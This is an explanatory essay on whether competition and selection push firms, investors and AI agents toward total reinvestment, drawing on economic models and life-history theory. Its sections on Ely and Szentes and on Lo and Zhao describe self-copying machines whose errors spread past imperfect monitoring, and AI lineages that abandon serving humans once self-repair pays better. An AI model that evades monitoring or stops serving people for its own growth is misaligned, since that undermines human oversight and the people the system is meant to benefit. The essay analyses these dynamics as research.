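Neither model predicts maximal saving. In Rogers's model, people save only when the return is high enough to make up for the delay and for helping a relative who carries half their genes. In Hansson and Stuart's model, selection stops favouring extra saving at the golden rule. In *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Hanson (1997) recommended Hansson and Stuart's paper to readers who wondered whether evolution would change what our descendants want. Both models' results depend on consumption helping people to survive and raise children, but if wealth can multiply without people, their consumption no longer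 contributes to its growth.

### Which investors end up owning the market

Selection among competing investors acts on the growth of their fortunes rather than their families, and anything an owner consumes reduces the fortune. The Cornell economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in papers published in 1992 and 2006.

In the 1992 analysis, investors follow fixed rules for saving and investing. If they all save the same share of their wealth, the one who follows the Kelly rule with accurate beliefs ends up with nearly all the wealth. If their saving rates differ, a high saver can end up richer than a better investor. Suppose one investor earns 5% a year in the long run and saves 99% of his wealth each year, consuming the rest, so his fortune grows by about 4.0% a year. Another earns 8% and saves 97%, so her fortune grows by about 4.8% and she gradually overtakes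 him. If she saved only 95%, her fortune would grow by 2.6% a year, more slowly than his.

The answer changes if investors choose their saving rates to get the most satisfaction from consumption over time. Let β be an investor's discount factor, the weight that she gives to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. Let u′(c) be the value to her of a little extra consumption when she already consumes c. If two investors have the same beliefs, and can insure against or bet on any event at the same prices, their choices satisfy

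u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = constant × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ

where t is the number of years. If β is 0.97 for the first investor and 0.95 for the second, the right side shrinks by about 2% a year. As long as total consumption in the economy stays within some limit, u₁′ can't fall to zero, so u₂′ must grow without bound. That happens only if the second investor's consumption falls towards nothing.

The more patient investor therefore wins, whatever their attitudes to risk. A cautious investor who holds safer assets than the Kelly rule recommends chooses to save enough to make up for it. This is the main difference from the case of fixed saving rates, where the wrong attitude to risk can keep an investor from winning.

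Accurate beliefs still matter. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, but the patient investor believes that 65% of years will be good. She loses to the impatient investor with accurate beliefs, because she loses more from bad bets than she gains from patience. If she believed the figure was 60%, she would still narrowly win.

Selection among investors has no golden rule, because consumption never helps a fortune to grow. Among investors with equally good judgement, the more patient always have an advantage. But the winner doesn't have to save everything. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, an investor with a yearly discount factor (β) of 0.97 consumes 3% of her wealth each year, and she will still come to own nearly all the wealth if the others each consume a larger share of theirs.

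### The argument from full automation

Real economies have not worked this way, partly because most income comes from wages. A worker with no capital can save some of their wages and become an investor. Trammell and Patel explain that wages also limit how far the income from capital can outgrow the income from labor. Hammers are worth less when there are not enough hands to use them, so as the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise.

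Full automation removes this correction. If robots and computers can produce everything people value, including more robots and computers, extra capital stays useful without extra workers. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and Trammell and Patel expect small differences in saving to produce enormous differences in wealth.

If two fortunes earn the same return and one owner spends 3% of his wealth a year while the other spends 5%, the thriftier owner gains on the other by about 2% a year. After a century, the ratio of his fortune to the other's has grown eightfold. This increase is the same whether capital earns 4% or 40%, so automation does not in itself make thrift more effective, but it leaves the losers without wages to rebuild their fortunes.

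Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to go to owners who start out richest, save the most, invest in the most Kelly-like way and commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. They claim that if investors save at equal rates and have equal access to investments, the probability that Kelly-like investors own any given share of the world, such as 99%, approaches one over time.

Starting wealth matters because the rich can buy investments that small investors can't. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Their shares are mostly available only to founders, employees and large investors. If returns are equal, a person with a small fortune can still overtake someone with a large one by saving more, but persistently lower returns may make that impossible.

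Commitment matters because one heir can undo the saving of several generations. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly, and AI agents may be easier to hold to an investment policy than human trustees. US law generally requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that did this while earning a 30% return would still grow by about 23.5% a year.

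The argument also depends on governments allowing all this to happen. Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital, and suggest that a minimum spending rate for individuals would stop the highest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. They think that if governments limited inequality permanently, the families with the most children might come to predominate instead. They don't predict when full automation will arrive.

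A commenter on the essay objected that AIs are more likely than rich people's descendants to own the capital. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know better than human owners which kinds were worth having. If this is right, the characteristics of the AIs and of the firms they run matter more than the saving habits of today's investors.

### Satiation, death and squandered fortunes

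In a 2026 interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel applied the selection argument to AI-run firms. He expects evolution among AIs, or at least among firms that contain them, to favour the ones that grow. These would probably save more than others and want unlimited amounts of some resource, such as computing power. He thinks the preferences of just a couple of such agents would eventually dominate the economy, because their part of it would grow faster than the rest.

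Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubted that people would keep accumulating wealth for its own sake. Most people get less from each extra dollar as they become richer, and they want wealth partly for the admiration it brings. As people run out of things they want capital to produce, the return on capital falls and the rich have less reason to invest. The rich also eventually die, and the great industrialists of the past spent much of their money on things like libraries.

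Suppose capital multiplies by R each year, and doubling an investor's consumption divides the value to her of another dollar by 2^γ, so a higher γ means she satiates faster. If she saves optimally, her wealth multiplies by (βR)^(1/γ) each year. The table illustrates the first two points with numbers, assuming β is 0.97.

| How quickly the investor satiates | Share of wealth consumed, 30% return | Growth of wealth, 30% return | Growth of wealth, 4% return |
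|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 3.0% | 26.1% | 0.9% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 13.6% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Very fast (γ = 4) | 18.5% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

At a 30% return, an investor who satiates slowly gains on one with γ = 2 by a factor of more than 100,000 in a century. At 4%, she gains by a factor of only about 1.5. Imas is therefore right that low returns would weaken this kind of selection. But satiation slows only the investors who experience it, and if a few don't, they end up owning most of the capital. Trammell made this point in the interview. (Blume and Easley's result, in which only patience and beliefs matter, does not apply here because total consumption keeps growing.)

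Whether returns would stay high is uncertain. Trammell pointed out that if one robot can build 100 robots in a year, the return measured in robots is enormous, but the price of a robot may fall almost as fast as their number rises. An investor who mainly wants to watch human dancers would then gain little by waiting, while one who wants robots, or galaxies full of them, would gain a great deal.

Imas accepted that Patel's conclusion follows for someone who simply wants to accumulate, but said such preferences are unusual. He had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions would be enough. He also agreed that living forever would change much of his argument. An AI-run firm need not die.

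Trammell replied that such exceptions have always existed. In his view, they haven't taken over the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Some people may also accumulate wealth for goals that are hard to satisfy, such as winning a contest for political or religious influence, or creating as many happy beings as possible.

Neither side offered data on how fortunes disappear, but a rough calculation shows that Trammell's explanation is plausible. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year in an economy growing by 3%, its share of the economy rises by 78% over a 30-year generation. An heir who squanders 44% of the fortune each generation would cancel the gain. With growth rates of 30% and 20%, the share would rise elevenfold and the heir would have to squander 91%, so careless heirs are a much weaker check when growth rates differ widely.

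Patel added that the Rockefellers' heirs could not have kept up with the economy even if they had tried, because index funds did not exist and a few companies they might have missed produced most of the later gains. Better trusts in the future would solve the problem of careless heirs, but not the problem of choosing which companies to own.

### Machines that copy themselves

Patel's argument concerns agents that want to grow. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) showed that machines could take over production even if no person, firm or machine wanted growth.

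Their economy uses machines and a fixed supply of electricity to make two things, more machines and consumer goods. Each machine runs software that contains a number h. The machine uses the first h units of its output to copy itself and its software, and turns the rest into consumer goods. Firms seek profit and decide how much electricity each machine gets, but can't change its software.

In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement for itself. If a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies, market prices can keep the error from spreading, provided buyers can read the software perfectly. A machine that makes too many copies and too few consumer goods sells for a low price, so firms have little reason to make more like it. They give it less electricity, and its descendants stay rare or disappear.

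If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones sell for the same price and get as much electricity as the others. At 1.1 copies each per generation, the faulty machines grow almost elevenfold in number in 25 generations. The next table shows the effect of this growth, using a simpler production rule than Ely and Szentes's. With H machines and one unit of electricity, total output is 4H/(1 + H).

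| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient number of machines is one. As self-copying machines spread, each gets less electricity and produces less. They stop spreading at three machines, when each produces just enough to replace itself and people get nothing. No other machine can then spread by copying itself faster, because none has enough electricity. As in the golden-rule economy, saving everything leaves nothing to consume. But selection drives this economy to that point, because the machines don't need consumer goods to reproduce.

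Ely and Szentes's main result is that monitoring does not prevent this if it is even slightly imperfect. If buyers see a noisy signal of what each machine produces, the efficient economy is still unstable, and the only stable outcome is the one with no consumption.

This is because small errors are hard to detect. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a machine makes a fraction ε more copies than it should, and market prices reduce that advantage by 5ε². A 50% error is then contained, because the correction is 125%, but a 10% error is not, because the correction is only 5%. Monitoring 20 times as effective would raise the correction to 100ε² and contain the 10% error, but errors below 1% would still spread. Ely and Szentes show that for small enough errors, the correction always shrinks faster than the advantage.

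This model is the clearest formal support for the idea that competition can lead to total reinvestment, but its result depends heavily on how machines acquire their software. If firms installed a checked master copy on every new machine, errors would not accumulate across generations. The model is also of little use for predicting how fast the shift to total reinvestment would happen. A type of machine that makes 1% more copies than the others would need about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, which would give people time to notice that they had fewer goods.

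### Evolving agents in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether market selection can change the behaviour of AI agents that know nothing about the market. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round they had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

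Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or piece of text, that the agent wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Each new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model that altered the prompts had no information about the market's rules. Neither did the agents, which also had no memory or feedback.

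The model might alter prompts in a particular direction even without selection, so the researchers added a neutral condition with no money. In this condition, they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
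|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they were large enough to matter. At the end, accuracy in the market with fines was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but the number of tokens was not, so selection may not have caused the increase in tokens. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy and the number of tokens both ended significantly lower than in the neutral condition.

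Accuracy collapsed even though that market did not reward wrong answers. Agents make fewer mistakes when they write out their working, but doing so uses more tokens, so selection for short answers also removed the working. The evolved prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

These agents resemble Alchian's travellers in that the group's behaviour changed although no agent was trying to adapt. In the last round, the average agent was still heading for bankruptcy, because writing 160 tokens to earn 100 units loses 60 units a round. With fines for mistakes, an agent needs to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and the average agent was right much more often than that.

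The experiment shows that selection of this kind can work on AI agents, but it otherwise has no bearing on reinvestment, because the agents never chose between saving, spending and expanding. An agent could not use its balance to pay for copies of itself, and a very rich agent was no more likely to be copied than any other among the five most profitable. The researchers, not the parents, supplied each new agent's 1,000 units. Agents also did not trade or communicate, and the researchers used only one model and one kind of task. A test of Patel's prediction would need agents that divide their earnings between copies, reserves and payments to an owner, and copies that take real resources to make.

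## What the biology shows about reinvestment by AI-run firms

A simple model of that three-way choice shows how far life-history theory bears on Patel's prediction. Suppose a firm owns a number of identical productive units, such as shops or data centres, and divides each year's income into three shares that add up to one. Expansion, e, creates new units. Upkeep, m, pays for the repairs, defence and reserves that keep existing units working. Payout, c, never comes back to the firm, like dividends that its owners spend on holidays. Each year the number of units multiplies by

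λ = 1 − 0.4(1 − m)² + 0.5e

With these invented numbers, a firm that spends nothing on upkeep loses 40% of its units a year, and one that spends half its income on upkeep loses 10%. Each tenth of income spent on expansion adds new units equal to 5% of the existing ones. Payout leaves less income for upkeep and expansion, though it does not appear in the formula.

| How the firm divides its income | Expansion | Upkeep | Payout | Growth factor (λ) | Size after 50 years, compared with the best split |
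|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything into expansion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 8% |
| Best split without payout | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 1.156 | 100% |
| Too much upkeep | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0 | 1.152 | 84% |
| Best upkeep, with a payout | 52.5% | 37.5% | 10% | 1.106 | 11% |
| Everything into upkeep | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.000 | Under 0.1% |

The firm that puts everything into expansion falls behind even the firm that pays a tenth of its income to its owners, because it loses units that it could have saved for less than the price of new ones. But after 50 years, the firm that pays its owners is itself about ninefold behind a firm with the best split between expansion and upkeep.

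Reinvestment includes upkeep as well as expansion. Life-history theory gives good reason to doubt that competition favours firms that spend everything on new units, but no reason to doubt that it favours firms that pay nothing out. What organisms withhold from their offspring mostly leads to more descendants later. A bird that raises five chicks instead of six may live to breed again, and an oak that puts resources into wood can produce acorns for centuries. Payout is more like a bird burning a tenth of its food with no benefit to itself or its relatives, and selection would remove a gene that caused this.

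Small payouts also do far more harm than small mistakes about upkeep. If a firm spends 0.1 too much or too little of its income on upkeep, its growth factor falls by only 0.004, whereas a payout of 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. As with reproductive effort, the loss from a small mistake grows with the square of the mistake. The loss from a payout grows in direct proportion to its size, because money paid out neither creates nor saves anything. At 0.01, a mistake lowers the growth factor by 0.00004 and a payout lowers it by 0.005.

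Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, derive a similar square rule for lineages of AI agents that must split between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If each action succeeds half the time, a lineage does best by splitting evenly. With a 60/40 split, it loses about 2% of its growth per generation, and with a 70/30 split, it loses nearly 9%. Firms could therefore differ in upkeep for a long time without much consequence, as birds seem to differ in reproductive effort.

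Payouts affect selection among firms only when they differ, as with the saving rates of Trammell and Patel's investors. If every firm pays out 10%, none falls behind by doing so.

### Evidence that growth has limits

The model assumes that a firm can neglect its existing operations by growing too fast. The economist Edith Penrose gave a reason to expect this in 1959. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* summarizes her argument that a firm's experienced managers limit how fast it can grow. New managers need time and attention from experienced ones, so existing operations suffer. A firm that grows fast in one period should therefore grow more slowly in the next.

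The principle of allocation applies to managers' time as it does to a plant's sugar. Suppose a chain has 20 branches and 20 experienced managers, each of whom can either run a branch or spend the year training two newcomers. If five of them train newcomers, the chain can open ten more branches next year, but a quarter of its current branches have no experienced manager this year.

Fast growth can also use up cash. Coad, Frankish and Storey (2019), in *Too fast to live?*, point out that a new firm often waits around 90 days for customers to pay but must pay for staff and equipment in advance. They used the bank records of 6,578 British businesses that started trading in spring 2004 to test whether growth endangers survival. They followed each business for up to ten years and counted it as dead if it stopped using its account without moving to another bank.

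Faster-growing firms were generally more likely to survive. Of the tenth of firms whose sales shrank most in the second year, only 47% survived the third. But when firms were ranked from slowest to fastest growth, survival was highest in the seventh or eighth tenth. Within the fastest quarter, firms that grew more were less likely to survive and more likely to default on their debts, so the extra closures were not owners selling up at a profit. This pattern disappeared when Coad and colleagues measured growth over three years, perhaps because firms that grew too fast had already closed.

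Dutch firms show a similar pattern. In *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, Zhou and van der Zwan analyzed millions of yearly observations from the national business register for 1999 to 2012. Firms whose workforce grew by up to 20% a year were the least likely to close. The risk of closure began to rise again at growth rates between 31% and 63%, depending on the measure of growth. In some analyses, however, this rise was absent among firms with ten or more employees.

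According to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup?* (2024), management researchers Lee and Kim studied 6.3 million job postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups. They treated a start-up's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the moment it began to scale up. Knowledge at Wharton reports that start-ups that began scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, and no more likely to end in a successful sale or stock-market listing. They were also less likely to run experiments on their products. They may have failed more often because they committed themselves before they knew what customers wanted, rather than because they neglected upkeep.

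None of these studies assigned growth rates at random, and owners who take more risks may both grow faster and fail more often. Even if fast growth does cause more failures, it may still be the better policy, just as a bird that dies earlier from raising more chicks may still leave more descendants. In the British data, a firm at the 90th percentile of second-year growth multiplied its sales by about 2.1, and one at the 75th percentile by about 1.4. On average, 77% of firms survived the following year. If the 75th-percentile firm had a 77% chance of surviving, the 90th-percentile firm's chance would have to fall below about 52% for its expected sales to be lower. In Coad and colleagues' regressions, the fastest-growing tenth of firms were significantly less likely to survive than moderate growers, but a difference can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than 25 percentage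 points.

The studies therefore support a trade-off between growth and survival, at least in small firms. They do not measure payout or show that the fastest growers do worse overall.

Reserves are a clearer case of upkeep that helps firms. In *Growth paths and survival chances*, Coad, Frankish and colleagues compare a new firm to a gambler whose wins and losses are mostly luck and who has to leave the table when the money runs out, so in their view survival depends mainly on the firm's accumulated resources. If a firm's reserves are equally likely to rise or fall by one unit each year, a firm that starts with one unit has a 69% chance of running out within five years, and one that starts with three units has a 22% chance.

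### When helping people counts as upkeep

Some spending that looks like payout is really upkeep, because it brings resources back. Lo and Zhao study an example in a second paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft, November 2026). They ask whether natural selection could favour AI systems that help people, even though helping uses resources the systems could have spent on copying themselves.

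Lo and Zhao model lineages of AI instances. The instances in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. An instance can use all its resources to replicate, or use some of them to provide a service to humans, which they call alignment. After a failure, humans prefer to restore the instances that helped them. A lineage can also invest in restoring itself.

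Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment. Let x be the share of resources that a lineage spends on serving humans, and i the share it spends on its own capacity for repair. If humans can identify helpful instances perfectly, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p log(Ax + Bi) + (1 − p) log(y(1 − x − i))

A is the restoration gained per unit spent on serving humans, B is the restoration gained per unit spent on self-repair, and y is the number of new instances one instance can finance in a normal generation.

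The formula shows why the result is all-or-nothing. In normal generations, only the total, x + i, matters. After a failure, each unit of x brings A and each unit of i brings B, however much the lineage has already spent. If B is even slightly larger than A, moving all the money from service to self-repair improves recovery and changes nothing else. The total stays at p even when this split changes, so a lineage that suffers a shared failure in 5% of generations always puts 95% of its resources into replication.

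For example, suppose that serving humans takes a tenth of an instance's resources and that A is 10. If B is 9, the best lineage has half its instances serving humans and spends nothing on self-repair. If B is 11, it spends 5% of its resources on self-repair and none of its instances serve humans. The switch happens when B is 10, or when B is 9 if humans judge only 95% of instances correctly and so sometimes restore the wrong ones.

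Payout does not survive in either case. The lineage serves humans only while they are the source of repairs that takes the fewest resources. A service that benefited everyone without helping the lineage in particular would disappear, because competing lineages would gain as much from it without using any of their own resources. For the same reason, firms' need for customers would not sustain payments to people. If a firm pays its owners a million dollars and they spend it evenly on the products of 100 firms, including that one, the firm gets back only 10,000 dollars in sales. However, if humans rewarded helpful systems in normal times with at least as much as the help had used up, selection would favour lineages in which every instance helped.

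The abrupt switch occurs only if either kind of repair can replace the other. If half the failures are instead damaged software that only the lineage can fix, and half are destroyed buildings that only humans can replace, the best lineage devotes 2.5% of its resources to each kind of protection. A quarter of its instances then keep serving humans however good it gets at self-repair. In Lo and Zhao's model, service also declines gradually if the lineage gets its self-repair capacity without using any resources. With a 5% chance of failure and perfect identification, service reaches zero when that capacity is about 53% of what humans can provide.

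Selection would also be slow. If B were twice A, a self-repairing lineage would grow no faster than a helpful one in normal generations but would recover twice as well after failures. Such a lineage would take about 133 generations on average to rise from 1% of the population to half, or roughly 33 to 133 years if a generation lasted three months to a year. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since the quantities are hard to estimate.

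### Cheap copies and claimed resources

Software is much easier to copy than a fish or a factory. In the model of a firm, cheaper copying lets each unit of income create more new units, which raises the 0.5 in the formula. Crowding can have the opposite effect. Once other firms have claimed the electricity, land and customers, a new unit is harder to set up and may sit idle.

| New units per existing unit if all income goes into expansion | Best share for upkeep | λ without payout | λ with a 10% payout |
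|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.600 | 1.500 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.400 | 1.320 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 1.156 | 1.106 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 1.025 | 1.005 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 |

At 0.8 and above, all-out expansion is the best policy because replacing broken units is cheaper than maintaining them, even though maintenance still has diminishing returns. Cheap copying therefore weakens the biological argument for restraint and makes payout more harmful.

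It could also relax Penrose's limit, if a firm could copy an experienced AI manager without taking up the original's time. Some evidence from human-run companies is consistent with this. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* reports that multinationals better able to develop new managers were less vulnerable to the Penrose effect. But a firm can't copy electricity, customers or cash in the bank, so these would limit its growth next.

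Identical copies also share their flaws. A firm that grows by 60% a year but has no backup still loses everything if one fault disables every copy. Copying therefore reduces the need to repair individual units and increases the need for reserves against bad years that affect all of them.

Crowding that only makes expansion harder pushes firms towards upkeep and makes payouts less of a disadvantage. In the last row of the table, a 10% payout leaves a firm 18% behind after 50 years, compared with a ninefold gap in the original example. The gap is smaller because the firm has nothing worth building, so the payout comes out of the least useful part of its upkeep.

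A crowded market does not always have this effect. If falling prices reduce every firm's growth factor by the same proportion, the best split stays the same. The firm with the payout still loses about 4.3% a year relative to the firm without one, but now it shrinks while its rival holds steady. This case resembles crowding that kills animals of every age, rather than crowding that kills only newborns. Firms may also fight over resources that others have claimed, which would restore the returns on expansion and make defence a larger part of upkeep.

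### Firms without a lifespan, and firms that buy each other

An animal near the end of its life can gain by putting everything into a last brood, but a firm has no fixed age at which it nears its end. Upkeep can benefit a firm indefinitely, which favours more upkeep than if its life were short.

An AI-run firm also has no natural date to start paying out. An owner who wants to spend money in 20 years should have the firm reinvest until then. At the growth factors in the first table, a tenth of the firm's income would then be 2.4 times what it would have been if the firm had paid out a tenth every year. But the owner's retirement is no reason for the firm to stop reinvesting, and a firm that continues will outgrow one that stops.

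Obsolescence can shorten the useful life of a firm's equipment even if the firm itself lasts. If a fifth of the units that survive each year become worthless because better machines have appeared, the best share for upkeep falls from 37.5% to about 22%. Fast technical progress thus favors less upkeep, as do predators that eat adult guppies.

Borrowing has no close parallel in most organisms. It lets a firm grow with other people's savings, so a firm that pays dividends can keep up with one that reinvests if lenders replace the money. This weakens selection against firms that pay dividends, although the lenders' own wealth still depends on how much they save.

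Debt also makes bad years more dangerous. Suppose a firm's assets earn 10% in nine years out of ten and lose 40% in the tenth. Without debt, it grows by about 3.5% a year in the long run. If it borrows as much as it owns, at 5% interest, its average yearly return is still 5%, but it shrinks by about 6% a year in the long run. Firms that borrow to expand therefore need larger reserves.

Mergers further complicate the comparison with organisms. When a firm that has neglected its reserves fails, another can buy its working units, which may then outlast the policy that ruined it. This favours firms that keep cash for such purchases. Buying units also lets firms expand in a full market, so they again have a use for money they would otherwise pay out.

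Zhou and van der Zwan found that firms that had grown through mergers, acquisitions or restructuring were less likely to close than firms that had grown only by hiring. Perhaps buying a working business avoids some of the strain of building one, but more productive firms may also be more likely to make acquisitions.

### How well policies are inherited

Selection can favour a policy only if it lasts, and a new chief executive can quickly reverse a firm's dividend policy. A firm can also copy a rival without being descended from it. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares the routines that store a firm's working knowledge to genes, but notes that institutions pass knowledge between organizations as well as from one generation to the next.

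Payouts can persist if firms' reinvestment policies are poorly inherited. Suppose that every year 2% of the capital in fully reinvesting firms comes under managers who start paying out 10%, and that no firm switches back. Reinvesting firms still grow faster, but the share of all capital held by firms with payouts levels off at about 46%. If more than 4.3% switches each year, the share held by reinvesting firms falls towards zero. Ordinary turnover among human managers and heirs could easily be that fast.

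AI-run firms might inherit policies much more faithfully. If a firm gives each new branch an exact copy of its decision-making software, the rate of switching could fall close to zero, and even a small payout would then put the firm at a lasting disadvantage. The heirs in Trammell and Patel who bind their descendants to a saving rule are trying to achieve the same faithful inheritance by law.

AI agents might also change their policies deliberately. In Lo and Zhao's first model, natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour if it starts out rare. Lineages that learn and pass on what they learn do not have to wait for a rare type to spread, and those that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt fastest, provided that learning is effective enough. Firms that could redesign themselves this way might find the best split between expansion and upkeep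 long before bankruptcies eliminated the firms with worse ones.

The agents could also arrive at the wrong behaviour. If they test variants against a faulty measure of success, a wider search brings them to it sooner. AI managers judged by the number of new branches would soon learn to neglect the old ones. If they were judged by dividends instead, they would learn to pay dividends, and the firm's owners might be content with that for decades while its share of the economy shrank. Lo and Zhao find that selection on actual growth can eventually correct such errors, but may do so slowly.
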